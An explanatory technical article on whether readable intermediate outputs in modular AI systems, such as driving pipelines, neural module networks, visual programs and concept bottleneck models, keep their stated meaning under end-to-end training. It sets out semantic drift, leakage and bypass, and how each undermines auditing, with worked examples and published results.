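# Do intermediate interfaces keep their meaning once modular systems are trained end to end?

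## What an interface is and what it means to keep its meaning

Engineers often build an AI system as a modular pipeline, a chain of parts that each do their own job. In a self-driving car, a perception part turns camera and laser readings into a list of nearby objects, a prediction part estimates where those objects will go, and a planner chooses the steering and braking. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) reports that Stanley, the car that won a 2005 driverless race run by the US military's research agency, used about thirty modules in six layers. Other pipelines answer a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, or identify a bird's features before naming its species.

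An interface is an output that one part of a modular system passes to the next, with a stated human meaning, such as a box that marks where a car is, a score for whether a bird has black wings, or a sub-question in English. The meaning is a claim about the world, so a person can check it, which is much of the appeal of modular design. Tampuu and colleagues write that after a malfunction, engineers can trace the first error, such as a missed detection, to the module that made it. But an interface leaves out whatever its designers did not think to include, so a planner that receives only 3D boxes cannot use the glow of headlights on a wall to infer a hidden car.

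End-to-end learning removes that restriction by applying gradient-based learning "to the system as a whole" (Glasmachers, 2017, *Limits of End-to-End Learning*). *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that several leading driving systems optimise all their components together but still keep a modular design with readable intermediate outputs. In these hybrids the boxes can still be inspected, but their accuracy is no longer the only training objective.

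### Three ways to train the parts

Take the smallest pipeline, with two parts. An encoder $f$ turns the input $x$ into an interface $z$, and a decoder $g$ turns $z$ into a decision $y$. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, lists three training regimes for classifiers that must first score named concepts, and the list carries over to any pipeline. In independent training, engineers fit $f$ to human labels for the interface, and fit $g$ to those same human labels, so the two parts never meet until deployment. In sequential training they fit $f$ first, freeze it, and then fit $g$ to what $f$ actually produces, errors included. Joint training, also called end-to-end training, adjusts both at once to minimise a weighted sum:

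$$L = L_{\text{task}}(g(f(x)), y) + \lambda \, L_{\text{aux}}(f(x), c)$$

Here $c$ is the human label for the interface. The second term is the auxiliary loss, which scores the interface against $c$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. When $\lambda = 0$, training uses no human labels for the interface. The final task can alter $f$ under joint training but not under the first two regimes.

How the task loss affects $f$ depends on the kind of value the interface carries. If $z$ is a number, such as a distance, the gradient of the loss reaches $f$'s adjustable parameters $\theta_f$ through the chain rule: $\partial L_{\text{task}}/\partial \theta_f = (\partial L_{\text{task}}/\partial z)(\partial z/\partial \theta_f)$. The first factor measures how a small change in $z$ would change the task loss, not whether $z$ is the correct distance in metres.

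Text is harder to train through because a word can't be changed by a small amount, so backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, cannot pass through the step in which a model picks one word from many. One alternative is a policy gradient, of which REINFORCE is the basic form. The model samples a message $z$, the rest of the pipeline runs, and the outcome earns a reward $R$. Training then follows the average of $R \, \nabla \log p(z)$, which makes messages with good outcomes more likely. This estimate is correct on average but very noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline from the reward. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) trains pipelines of language models this way, using groups of four or eight samples to compute the baseline.

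The other way is a relaxed sampling step, Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, introduced. It replaces the single chosen word with a weighted blend of words. If the model gives word $i$ the probability $\pi_i$, the weight of that word in the blend is

$$y_i = \frac{\exp((\log \pi_i + \epsilon_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\log \pi_j + \epsilon_j)/\tau)}$$

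where each $\epsilon_i$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and $\tau$ is a temperature. Near $\tau = 0$ almost all the weight falls on one word. At higher temperatures it spreads over many, and gradients flow through the blend smoothly. A "straight-through" variant sends only the top word forward and uses the blend just for the gradient. *EGG* (2019), a toolkit for experiments in which networks develop a language, offers both methods and a hybrid in which the receiver learns by backpropagation and the sender by REINFORCE. No term in either formula depends on whether a message is true, or even on whether it is English.

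### Why the final task leaves the meaning open

Suppose $f$ and $g$ solve the task. Let $h$ be any invertible function, meaning one whose effect some other function $h^{-1}$ exactly undoes. Then

$$(g \circ h^{-1}) \circ (h \circ f) = g \circ f$$

The encoder $h \circ f$ transforms the interface and the decoder $g \circ h^{-1}$ undoes the transformation, so the pipeline gives the same output for every possible input. The task loss is therefore identical, and more task data cannot distinguish the two systems. The argument requires a decoder flexible enough to absorb $h^{-1}$. Halving one weight makes up for a doubled number, but a scrambled vocabulary takes much more relearning. The auxiliary loss must also be absent or weak, because it is the only loss term that depends directly on $z$.

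In practice, an interface can lose information, not just be relabelled invertibly, while the system's answers stay correct. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study a toy task in which a network sees two handwritten digits and must decide whether their sum is odd. The network can replace every even digit with 0 and every odd digit with 1 and still answer perfectly, but its output no longer identifies the original digits. With digits from 0 to 4, they count 64 wrong solutions when the rule from digits to answer is fixed in advance, and about 100,000 when the system also learns the rule. Trained models do reach such solutions, and one scored 0.99 out of 1 on the answers but 0.07 on the digits.

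In the same experiments, however, a network trained without digit labels to give the sum itself scored 0.98 on the sums and 0.99 on the digits. So a final task can determine what an interface means if its answers carry enough information to leave only one consistent reading. Most decisions that matter to an auditor carry much less information, such as whether to stop or go, or whether to approve or refuse.

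Writing the decision rule by hand does not guarantee that an interface keeps its meaning either. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Because both require the same action, a network can learn a "red light" signal that also turns on for pedestrians. Every stop is still correct, but the stated reason is sometimes false. If the rule is then changed so that the car may pass a red light in an emergency when no pedestrian is on the road, the car can no longer rely on that signal, because it treats a pedestrian as a red light and drives towards them.

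### A car that brakes at 20 metres

Suppose a perception module outputs the distance $d$ to the nearest obstacle in metres, and the planner brakes when that number is below 20. Engineers then train the two modules jointly on braking decisions, with no auxiliary loss. Training relabels the distance, so that perception now outputs $2d$ and the planner brakes below 40.

| True distance | Log before | Log after | Decision, before and after |
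|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 12 | 24 | brake |
| 18 m | 18 | 36 | brake |
| 25 m | 25 | 50 | drive on |
| 60 m | 60 | 120 | drive on |

Every decision is unchanged and every log entry is wrong.

The relabelling argument shows only that nothing holds the scale in place, but training can also change it. Say the planner computes a braking probability $\sigma(T - z)$, where $T$ is the threshold and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. For an obstacle at 19 metres, the original pair gives $\sigma(20 - 19) = 0.73$ and the doubled pair gives $\sigma(40 - 38) = 0.88$. Both pairs brake, but the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right action, falls from 0.31 to 0.13. Training in this set-up therefore favours the larger scale, and tripling would lower the loss further. Cao and colleagues expect something similar outside language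 models: a vision module trained jointly with a controller could drift from estimating positions to "emitting whatever coordinates make that controller succeed".

Passengers would notice nothing until someone replaced a part. A new planner that used the documented 20-metre rule would receive the value 36 for an obstacle 18 metres away and keep driving.

This failure is semantic drift, in which the interface's output stops matching its stated meaning. It can be tested by comparing the output with human labels, here a measured distance, and the comparison has to use the stated unit. Many research metrics deliberately ignore units. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), a paper on evaluating learned representations, counts a representation that equals the true factors up to reordering and rescaling as the strongest kind of success. Every metric should give it a perfect score of 1, according to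 the paper, whose canonical example includes a factor multiplied by two. Bortolotti and colleagues' definition of "intended semantics" likewise allows reordering and invertible transformations, provided the decoder undoes them. This is sensible for a researcher who wants to know whether a network has found the right quantities, but it doesn't help someone reading a log that gives distances in metres.

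An interface can drift only if it had a meaning to begin with, and some never did. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) examined networks assembled from modules that their designers had given names such as "find" and "filter". Training on the final answer alone did not require the modules to do what their names describe, and a "find dogs" module could miss some of the dogs because it had also learned to do the filtering. A pretrained language model's messages, by contrast, are ordinary English before joint training starts, and researchers have measured how the English of two translation agents deteriorates during that training.

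An interface that lost its meaning calls for different evidence and a different repair from one that never acquired it. Showing a loss requires measurements from both before and after joint training. The earlier model can then serve as an anchor, as when Cao and colleagues penalise departures from a frozen copy of it. An interface that never acquired its meaning has no good earlier version to return to, so its designers have to supply the meaning from outside, for instance through an auxiliary loss, as Subramanian and colleagues did.

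### Leakage and bypass

Suppose perception reports correct distances again, along with a probability that the obstacle is a vehicle. For a clear view of a car, that probability is 0.9700 on dry roads and 0.9703 on wet roads. The planner has learned to use this difference, and brakes at 20 metres in the dry and 30 in the wet. This is an example of leakage, which happens when an interface carries information beyond its stated meaning and the next part uses it. Comparing the output with human labels doesn't reveal the problem, because there is a vehicle and 97% is a reasonable confidence. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage does not hurt performance, which makes it hard to spot. Leakage can happen even when the encoder is frozen, because a decoder trained afterwards can still exploit an accidental pattern in the decimals.

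The excess information in leakage is usually measured with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. By Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions, a learned concept $\hat{C}_i$ leaks about another concept $C_j$ when $I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$, where $C_i$ is the true label, and about the task $Y$ when $I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$. In the driving example, suppose that half of all roads are wet and that vehicles are equally common on wet and dry roads. The true answer to "is it a vehicle?" then carries 0 bits about the road surface, but the reported probability for a car in clear view carries 1 bit because it reveals whether the road is wet. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns both comparisons into scores.

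These quantities can only be estimated when outputs are continuous, so a cruder check is useful. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) rounded a model's concept scores to yes or no at 0.5. Rounding doesn't change the model's yes-or-no answers, but it lowered accuracy in models trained on machine-made concept labels, and they conclude that those models relied on leakage. The check probably overstates the problem somewhat, because rounding also removes legitimate information about uncertainty by turning both 0.55 and 0.99 into "yes".

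Researchers disagree about whether leakage is bad at all. Designers can seldom list every concept a task needs, and a system limited to an incomplete list makes worse decisions. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore defends a "benign" form of leakage that improves accuracy while leaving the model responsive to human corrections, and adds that when the list is incomplete, even a leak-free model's concepts cannot fully explain its predictions. The point about accuracy seems right, since leakage that makes a car brake earlier on a wet road improves its driving. The point about explanation is weaker for audits, because if a planner receives only the rounded values, an outsider can replay each of its decisions from the log, even if those decisions are poor.

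The last failure is bypass, in which the final decision draws on another route and the readable output has little or no influence on it. In this example, the distance $d$ and the probability are both clean, but the planner also receives the internal features, the large arrays of numbers from which perception computes $d$. The planner learns to brake from the features and ignores $d$. The logged distance still passes both of the earlier tests because it is accurate to the centimetre and contains nothing extra.

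Researchers who study communication between artificial agents ran into the same problem. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) distinguishes positive signaling, where a message correlates with what the sender observed or intends to do, from positive listening, where the message changes the receiver's behaviour. The first does not imply the second because, as the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes, a receiver may ignore even an informative message. Measuring the message's causal influence on the receiver shows whether it does.

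The test for bypass is to intervene by changing the interface's value by hand, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the final output changes as the meaning implies. If $d$ is changed from 50 to 10, the car should brake. A drifted interface can also fail this test, even when the planner depends entirely on it. In the doubled system, an auditor who enters 30 metres expects the car to drive on, but it brakes. The interface should therefore be compared with labels first. Intervening can also change which route the system uses. One of the architectures that Skirzyński and colleagues tested predicts from the image until someone corrects a concept, and from the concepts afterwards. Its response to corrections is therefore little evidence of how it decides when nobody is correcting it.

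### What auditability requires

A system is auditable if an outsider can use its recorded interfaces to reconstruct a decision, locate the part at fault, and test a correction. This requires more than readable output, and each of the three failures interferes with it differently.

Reconstruction means showing how the recorded values led to the action. Leakage makes this impossible when the log keeps only ordinary precision. For example, two entries might both read "vehicle, 97%, 25 metres" even though the car braked in one case and drove on in the other, and the difference could not be explained from the log.

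To locate a fault, the auditor compares each part's output with what that part should have produced. Drift makes this comparison point to the wrong part. Someone who knows the 20-metre rule and sees that the car braked at a logged 36 metres will suspect the planner, even though the braking was right and the error is in the units of the perception module's output. Modules that never learned their named jobs cause a similar problem. Subramanian and colleagues observe that when such a system answers wrongly, it is hard to tell which module caused the error.

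Engineers can test a correction by putting the right value into the interface and checking that the decision comes out right. After a collision, for example, an engineer might find that perception misjudged a distance, enter the true distance, and rerun the case. If the decision bypasses the interface, the rerun ends in the same collision, and retraining perception to report better distances may not prevent the next one.

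## Question answering built from named modules

A neural module network answers a question by running a short program whose steps are small neural networks. Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced the design in 2016. Each step has a name and an output that a person can inspect. For several years, researchers mostly judged these outputs by looking through a few examples. Subramanian and colleagues were the first to score them systematically against human annotations. They measured what they call module-wise faithfulness, or whether each module performs the operation its name describes.

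### From a sentence to a program

A parser first turns the text into a program. "All the dogs are black" becomes:

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The second half, which counts the black dogs, runs from the innermost module outward. An object detector has already proposed 36 boxes per image. The "find" module receives the word "dogs" and the visual features of the boxes, and outputs the probability that each box shows a dog. The "filter" module receives those probabilities and the word "black", scores each box for blackness, and multiplies that score by the box's dog probability. The "count" module turns the results into a number, and "equal" compares the two counts.

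The table gives the outputs for a picture of a black dog, a white dog and a black cat in two cases, when both modules do their named jobs and when "find" does both jobs at once.

| Box | "find", as named | "filter", as named | "find", doing both jobs | "filter", passing its input on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| White dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Count | | 1 | | 1 |

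Both networks count 1 black dog, so training on that count cannot distinguish them. Even the full sentence may not expose the faulty "find". Its program also counts the output of "find" alone, so the error should make the two counts equal and give "true" instead of the correct answer, "false". But "find" can behave differently in different sentences, and a flexible "count" can make up for its errors. The network mentioned earlier, whose "find" module missed a dog, still judged this sentence correctly.

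### Scoring each module against human labels

For images, Subramanian and colleagues used NLVR2, a dataset of sentences that are each true or false of a pair of photographs. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have output. For text, they used DROP, a set of multi-step questions about written passages, and marked the words each module should have picked out in 215 questions. Both tests supplied the correct program, so parser errors could not count against the modules.

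On images, a module selects a box when it gives that box a probability above 0.5. The selection is correct if the area the box shares with a human-drawn box is more than half the area the two cover together. Precision $P$ is the fraction of selected boxes that are correct, and recall $R$ is the fraction of human-drawn boxes that some selected box matches. The score is $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, averaged over examples. The highest possible average is 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposes no suitable box.

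| Network | Accuracy on the final answer | Faithfulness, all modules | Faithfulness, "find" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, a model without modules | 71.7% | – | – |
| Modules with Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Modules with Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Modules with Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Graph-count, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Graph-count, pretrained on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
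| Graph-count, both remedies | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The network with Layer-count, the most flexible counting module, was almost as accurate as the model without modules, but its module outputs were nearly worthless as explanations. The best remedy quadrupled the faithfulness score and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Random guessing gets half of these questions right, so this drop, which Subramanian and colleagues call minimal, was about an eighth of the network's accuracy above chance.

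The size of the improvement depends on how the score is averaged. Pooling all examples before computing the score gives a rise from 0.11 to 0.38, with a ceiling of 0.77. Averaging over every separate use of a module gives a smaller rise, from 0.39 to 0.55, with a ceiling of 0.92. Both methods put the two networks in the same order. In the pooled results, only about 7% of the boxes that the modules selected with Layer-count matched a human-drawn one.

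On text, each module outputs a probability $p_j$ for every word $j$ in the passage. If the annotators marked $N$ correct spans of words, the error is

$$I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j \in \text{span } i} p_j$$

A module that puts half its probability on the single correct span has an error of 0.69, and lower is better. With two correct spans, the lowest possible error is 1.39, because the module must divide its probability between them. The minimum therefore varies with the number of correct spans, so the errors are useful only for comparing networks on the same questions. The network had an average error of 11.2 when trained on final answers and some example programs.

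### Why modules did each other's work

A true-or-false answer carries at most one bit, while "find" outputs 72 probabilities for a pair of images. The design of the other modules therefore strongly influences what those probabilities come to mean.

Layer-count is the clearest example. It receives the visual features of the boxes, weighted by the probabilities from the earlier modules, and passes them through further trainable layers, so it can recognise objects itself. In one case "find" gave meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes, but "count" still returned the correct answer, three. Layer-count comes close to being the flexible decoder that the relabelling argument requires.

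At the opposite extreme, Sum-count has no trainable parameters and just adds up the probabilities, so its count can improve only if the earlier modules output better probabilities. This makes the counting crude. Twenty boxes at 5% each add up to a count of one even when no object is there, and a dog under two overlapping boxes counts twice. Graph-count learns to discount overlapping and low-confidence boxes, using fewer than 300 parameters and no access to the visual features. It was 1.2 points more accurate than Sum-count and equally faithful.

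A second problem is that LXMERT, the pretrained model underneath the modules, represents each word in the context of its whole sentence. In "red car", the representation of "car" may also express "red", so "find" may select only the red cars, leaving nothing for "filter" to remove. When asked to find llamas, one network selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and these llamas were not eating. To prevent this, Subramanian and colleagues hid every word that the module was not supposed to use. This raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.33 but lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 67.3%, since context also helps a model understand a word.

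When a module is missing, another module may have to do its job. To locate the longest touchdown in a football report, "find" should mark every touchdown and "find-max-num" should choose the longest. Without "find-max-num", "find" has to mark only the longest one. The experimental evidence is less convincing than this explanation. Subramanian and colleagues describe the error of 8.4 after removing the sorting and comparison modules as a deterioration. It is worse than the 6.5 of their best text network, but better than the 11.2 of the network trained without any labels for its modules.

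The text network also had an optional "extract-answer" module, which predicts the answer directly from the passage. Whenever the parser chose it, the readable modules received no training on that question, and the shared text encoder learned to do the reasoning internally. In networks trained without example programs, removing this module lowered the error from 9.5 to 6.9 but also lowered the task score from 63.5 to 60.8. The module had been useful for questions that the named modules could not express.

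The remaining remedy is an auxiliary loss on the module outputs. For images, the researchers pretrained "find" and "filter" on questions from another dataset, GQA, whose pictures already had labelled objects. With Graph-count, this raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.36 without reducing accuracy. For text, simple heuristics supplied labels only for the modules that find numbers and dates. The average error still fell from 11.2 to 6.5, while the task score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Modules without labels also improved, with the error of "find" falling from 13.7 to 7.6. This remedy requires finding or constructing labels, which is harder for some concepts than for others. Even in the improved image network, "find" averaged 0.71 for dogs, a common object in the dataset, but 0.05 for safety pins.

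Most of these modules were trained on the final task from the start, so they never acquired a meaning that they could later lose. The "find" and "filter" modules are a partial exception because they were pretrained on labelled boxes. They may have lost some of what they learned during the later training on true-or-false answers, but the published scores were all measured after that stage, so they can't show whether this happened.

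### Whether faithful modules generalise better

Modules that do their named jobs should still work when recombined for new kinds of question. This worked on text, where Subramanian and colleagues trained a network on questions that needed a maximum or "greater than", then tested it on questions that needed a minimum or "less than". The task score was 32.3 without module labels and 78.3 with them. On images, they tested longer programs, programs with more filters, and combinations of modules not seen in training. The more faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

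The text result is confounded because the labels gave the network extra information about numbers and dates as well as making its modules more faithful. The image result is also limited because a network at 0.47 is still far from doing what its module names describe. More recent work hasn't settled the question. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, conclude from visual logic puzzles that connecting images to the right symbols is not enough for generalisation. But their "grounding-only" model was trained on finished puzzle solutions, with no separate labels for the symbols, so the experiment provides little evidence about modules whose outputs are known to be correct.

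### Programs that call pretrained models

Many later systems use modules that already have a meaning, so the modules do not need to acquire one. A language model writes a program that calls ready-made object detectors and question-answering models. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) attributes the change to the difficulty of learning the programs and the modules at the same time. With ready-made modules, people can locate faults. *Visual Programming* (2022), which describes the VisProg system, examined about 100 samples per task and found that wrong programs affected 16% of the GQA samples. On NLVR, it traced many errors to one question-answering module and estimated that a better one could improve performance by up to 24%.

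A program can be wrong even when the modules it uses work correctly. *ViUniT* (Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of programs are incorrect even when their answers are right. The full text of the 2024 version, *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, describes a human check of 100 programs with right answers, in which only 33% of the programs were correct. The two figures may refer to different samples, or one may be a mistake, but even the lower error rate means that an auditor cannot take a right answer as proof of a valid program. ViUniT runs each program on generated test images with known answers, which reduced the number of programs that were right for the wrong reasons by 40%.

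Ready-made modules also make it possible to ask what joint training does to a meaning that already exists. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, fine-tuned the visual models inside VisProg using only final answers. Normally each module passes on its single best guess, which blocks the gradient. They kept the whole probability distribution instead, so that the probability of a sub-answer $a$ to a sub-question $q$ about an object $o$ in image $I$ becomes

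$$P(a) = \sum_k P(a \mid \text{crop}_k, q)\, P(\text{crop}_k \mid I, o)$$

where $k$ runs over the detector's candidate boxes. Fixed logical rules then combine the sub-answers. Accuracy rose from 73.6% to 81.2% on NLVR2 and from 44.9% to 64.9% on Open Images, another set of visual questions. In a manual check of 100 examples from each dataset, errors from the visual models fell by 7 and 24 percentage points.

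This is encouraging, and the fixed rules probably help because, like Sum-count, they have no parameters that could undo a scrambled output. But the check sorted wrong final answers by cause, so it would miss a wrong sub-answer that led to a right final answer. Such errors can arise in training. Suppose the question is whether a picture contains a plastic laptop or a plastic chair, and only the chair is plastic. If the modules give "yes" probabilities of 0.3 for the laptop and 0.6 for the chair, the rule for "or" gives $1 - 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.72$. Training towards the correct answer, "yes", raises both probabilities, even though the laptop is not plastic. Other questions about laptops may correct the error, but confirming this would require scoring the sub-answers against labels.

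### Crops that look right and change nothing

Some newer vision-language models choose when to crop and enlarge part of an image, without using a written program. Reinforcement learning rewards them mainly for the final answer. The crop is the interface, and it is meant to show the evidence for that answer.

*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checked this on V\*, a benchmark that asks about small objects in large images. It used GPT-4o to judge whether any of a model's crops showed the object in question. GPT-4o found such a crop for 57% of the correct answers from the model DeepEyes and 43% of those from Pixel-Reasoner. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replaced every crop with a random piece of the same image, and the accuracy of DeepEyes on V\* went from 83.3% to 83.8%. Together, the results show bypass in DeepEyes, because its accuracy did not depend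 on the crops even though more than half of its correct answers came with a relevant one.

Other models did depend on their crops. When given random crops, Mini-o3's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 23.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 91.1% to 30.4%. Part of the drop occurred because the models kept requesting new crops until they reached the limit, but accuracy stayed well below normal even when Wang and colleagues forced an answer at that point. They suspect that models learn to ignore their crops when only the final answer is rewarded, and say that proving this would require training runs that differ only in the reward. Hou and colleagues came close to this in experiments that started from the same model, where the model rewarded for accuracy alone eventually reasoned in text and cropped little.

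Hou and colleagues trained their model CodeV with an added reward for relevant crops, an auxiliary signal on the interface. On V\*, CodeV gave a correct answer and used a relevant crop in 68% of attempts, compared with 50% for DeepEyes, though both models answered 84.8% of the questions correctly. The crops still had limited influence on the answers. When Hou and colleagues replaced them with random crops, CodeV changed its later cropping in 44.5% of cases but its final answer in only 8.9%. The answer often stayed the same because the model fell back on reasoning in text.

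## Image classifiers that must pass through human concepts

The vision-language models in the last section could ignore their crops because they also had the full image. A concept bottleneck model instead turns the image into scores for named concepts, such as "black wings" or "bone spurs", and computes its answer from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed how to convert an ordinary neural network to this form by resizing one layer to hold one number per concept and adding an auxiliary loss that trains each number to match human labels for its concept. Joint training minimises the weighted sum from the first section, with one auxiliary term per concept. As the weight $\lambda$ of those terms grows, the concept labels dominate, and joint training approaches sequential training.

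The design rules out bypass, since every decision goes through the scores, but it leaves room for drift and leakage.

### Accurate concepts that people could not correct

Koh and colleagues tried all three training regimes on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis on a four-level scale in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. The second was to identify which of 200 species appeared in each of 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes. In the table, X-ray errors are root mean square errors (RMSE) and bird errors are the share of wrong answers. The last row shows a network trained without a concept loss. To measure its concept errors, the researchers fitted simple classifiers to its internal activations after training.

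| Training | Arthritis grade | Bird species | X-ray concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| No concept loss | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

Joint training improved the species predictions and left the concepts about as accurate as before. This is limited evidence that the concepts kept their meaning, because Koh and colleagues picked a $\lambda$ for each dataset that kept concept accuracy high (1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds). They also replaced the attribute labels of each bird photograph with the majority labels for its species. Every crow therefore counts as having black wings, even in a photograph that hides them, so a network that recognises crows can get the attribute right without using the wings. This probably explains why training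 on species made the bird concepts slightly more accurate.

The models differed more when the researchers replaced their concept values with the human labels. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model gave slightly worse answers than the other two before any correction, but the best answers once all ten concepts were correct, because its decoder had been trained on true values. In another joint model, with $\lambda$ cut from 1 to 0.01, entering the true values made the answers slightly worse, much as a true distance caused the planner to err in the doubled car example.

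In the joint and sequential bird models, the decoder receives unbounded numbers, positive for "yes" and negative for "no", so a person correcting a concept has to choose how large a number to enter. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the values that occurred in training for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". Corrections improved the independent and sequential models but not the joint one, which had the lowest concept error of the three. When they retrained the joint model with a decoder that received probabilities between 0 and 1, corrections worked, but the species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. The first joint model got 96.9% of its concepts right, so comparing its concepts with human labels did not reveal that people would be unable to correct it.

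### One score doing the work of ten

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained X-ray models with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck at a time, and compared them with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. If a concept's score held only what its name implies, no model should do much better than this predictor. The table gives the RMSE of the predicted grade.

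| Concept values | First concept only | Tenth concept only | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The true value of the tenth concept predicts the grade poorly, but a jointly trained score named after that concept predicted the grade almost as well as all ten scores together.

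A model's estimate of a concept can beat the true value without leakage, because the human labels used as true values are coarse and sometimes wrong. That may be why even independent training beat the true value of the first concept. But sequential training gained at most 0.09 on any concept, while joint training gained between 0.11 and 0.36. Margeloiu and colleagues published no accuracy figures for these single concepts, so some of the gain may come from the score drifting away from the concept and towards the grade.

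In the same year, Mahinpei and colleagues linked the problem to the scores being continuous. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, they showed that a decoder can exploit information about other concepts or the final label when it receives probabilities or unbounded scores. A small example shows how a score can carry this information and still be correct. Suppose the answer is "yes" when at least one of two concepts is present, and each is present half the time, independently of the other.

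| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Answer | Learned score for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.1 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.4 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.9 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 |

The learned score matches the true concept 1 in every row when rounded at 0.5. But it equals 0.1 exactly when the answer is "no", so it alone determines the answer. The true concept 1 carries $I(C_1;Y) = 0.31$ bits about the answer, while the learned score carries $I(\hat{C}_1;Y) = 0.81$ bits, the answer's full entropy. By the conditions in the first section, this is leakage about the task. The score also leaks about another concept, because it carries 0.5 bits about concept 2 while the true concept 1 carries none.

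### What increases leakage

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini and colleagues trained networks on this same either-or task. When they set $\lambda$ to 0.01, the scores for the first concept came to resemble the answer more than the concept. To compare such cases, they express task leakage as a fraction of the total uncertainty $H(Y)$ about the answer:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{C}_i;Y) - I(C_i;Y)}{H(Y)}\right)$$

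The learned score in the table has a CTL of 0.62. A second measure compares the amount of information shared by pairs of learned concepts with the amount shared by pairs of true concepts. The researchers applied both measures to three synthetic datasets, the bird photographs and a set of skin-lesion images.

Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage, but only to a minimum above zero. This minimum was higher when the decoder received unbounded scores than when it received probabilities. Above a $\lambda$ of about 10, training became unreliable. On one synthetic dataset, only three of five runs reached 90% task accuracy, and on another, leakage rose again. Models with separately trained parts and yes-or-no concepts had leakage scores close to zero, as expected.

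Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, presumably because the remaining scores came to encode some of the missing information. Using a decoder too simple for the task also increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons. A decoder that is too rigid shifts some of its computation into the concept scores, whereas the problem in the module networks was a counting module so flexible that it took over computation meant for neighbouring modules.

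Two models that differed only in $\lambda$, 0.1 for one and 0.01 for the other, both classified every image of a synthetic dataset correctly and got every concept right. When Parisini and colleagues entered the true value of every concept, the model with $\lambda = 0.1$ stayed at 100% accuracy, while the model with $\lambda = 0.01$ fell to about 33%. The second model's decoder had apparently come to depend on particular values between 0 and 1, and exact zeros and ones removed the information it was using.

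Across eight datasets and variants, the correlation between task leakage and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. In an ordinary concept bottleneck, a fall in accuracy after correct interventions reveals leakage, but a rise does not rule it out.

### Training on shuffled labels

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) uses a test that avoids estimating mutual information. Park shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a truck might receive the concepts of a frog, and retrained each model from scratch. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or its class, so a model whose answers depend on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance.

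The harder of the two datasets has 100 kinds of object, so chance accuracy is 1%. A vision-language model labelled its 892 concepts. An ordinary bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts scored 1.0%. Park's own model, which also uses yes-or-no concepts but updates related ones when a person corrects one, scored the same. A model that draws its concepts from a learned bell-shaped distribution scored 5.0%. A "label-free" model, whose decoder receives continuous scores, scored 65.3%, about the same as with the real labels.

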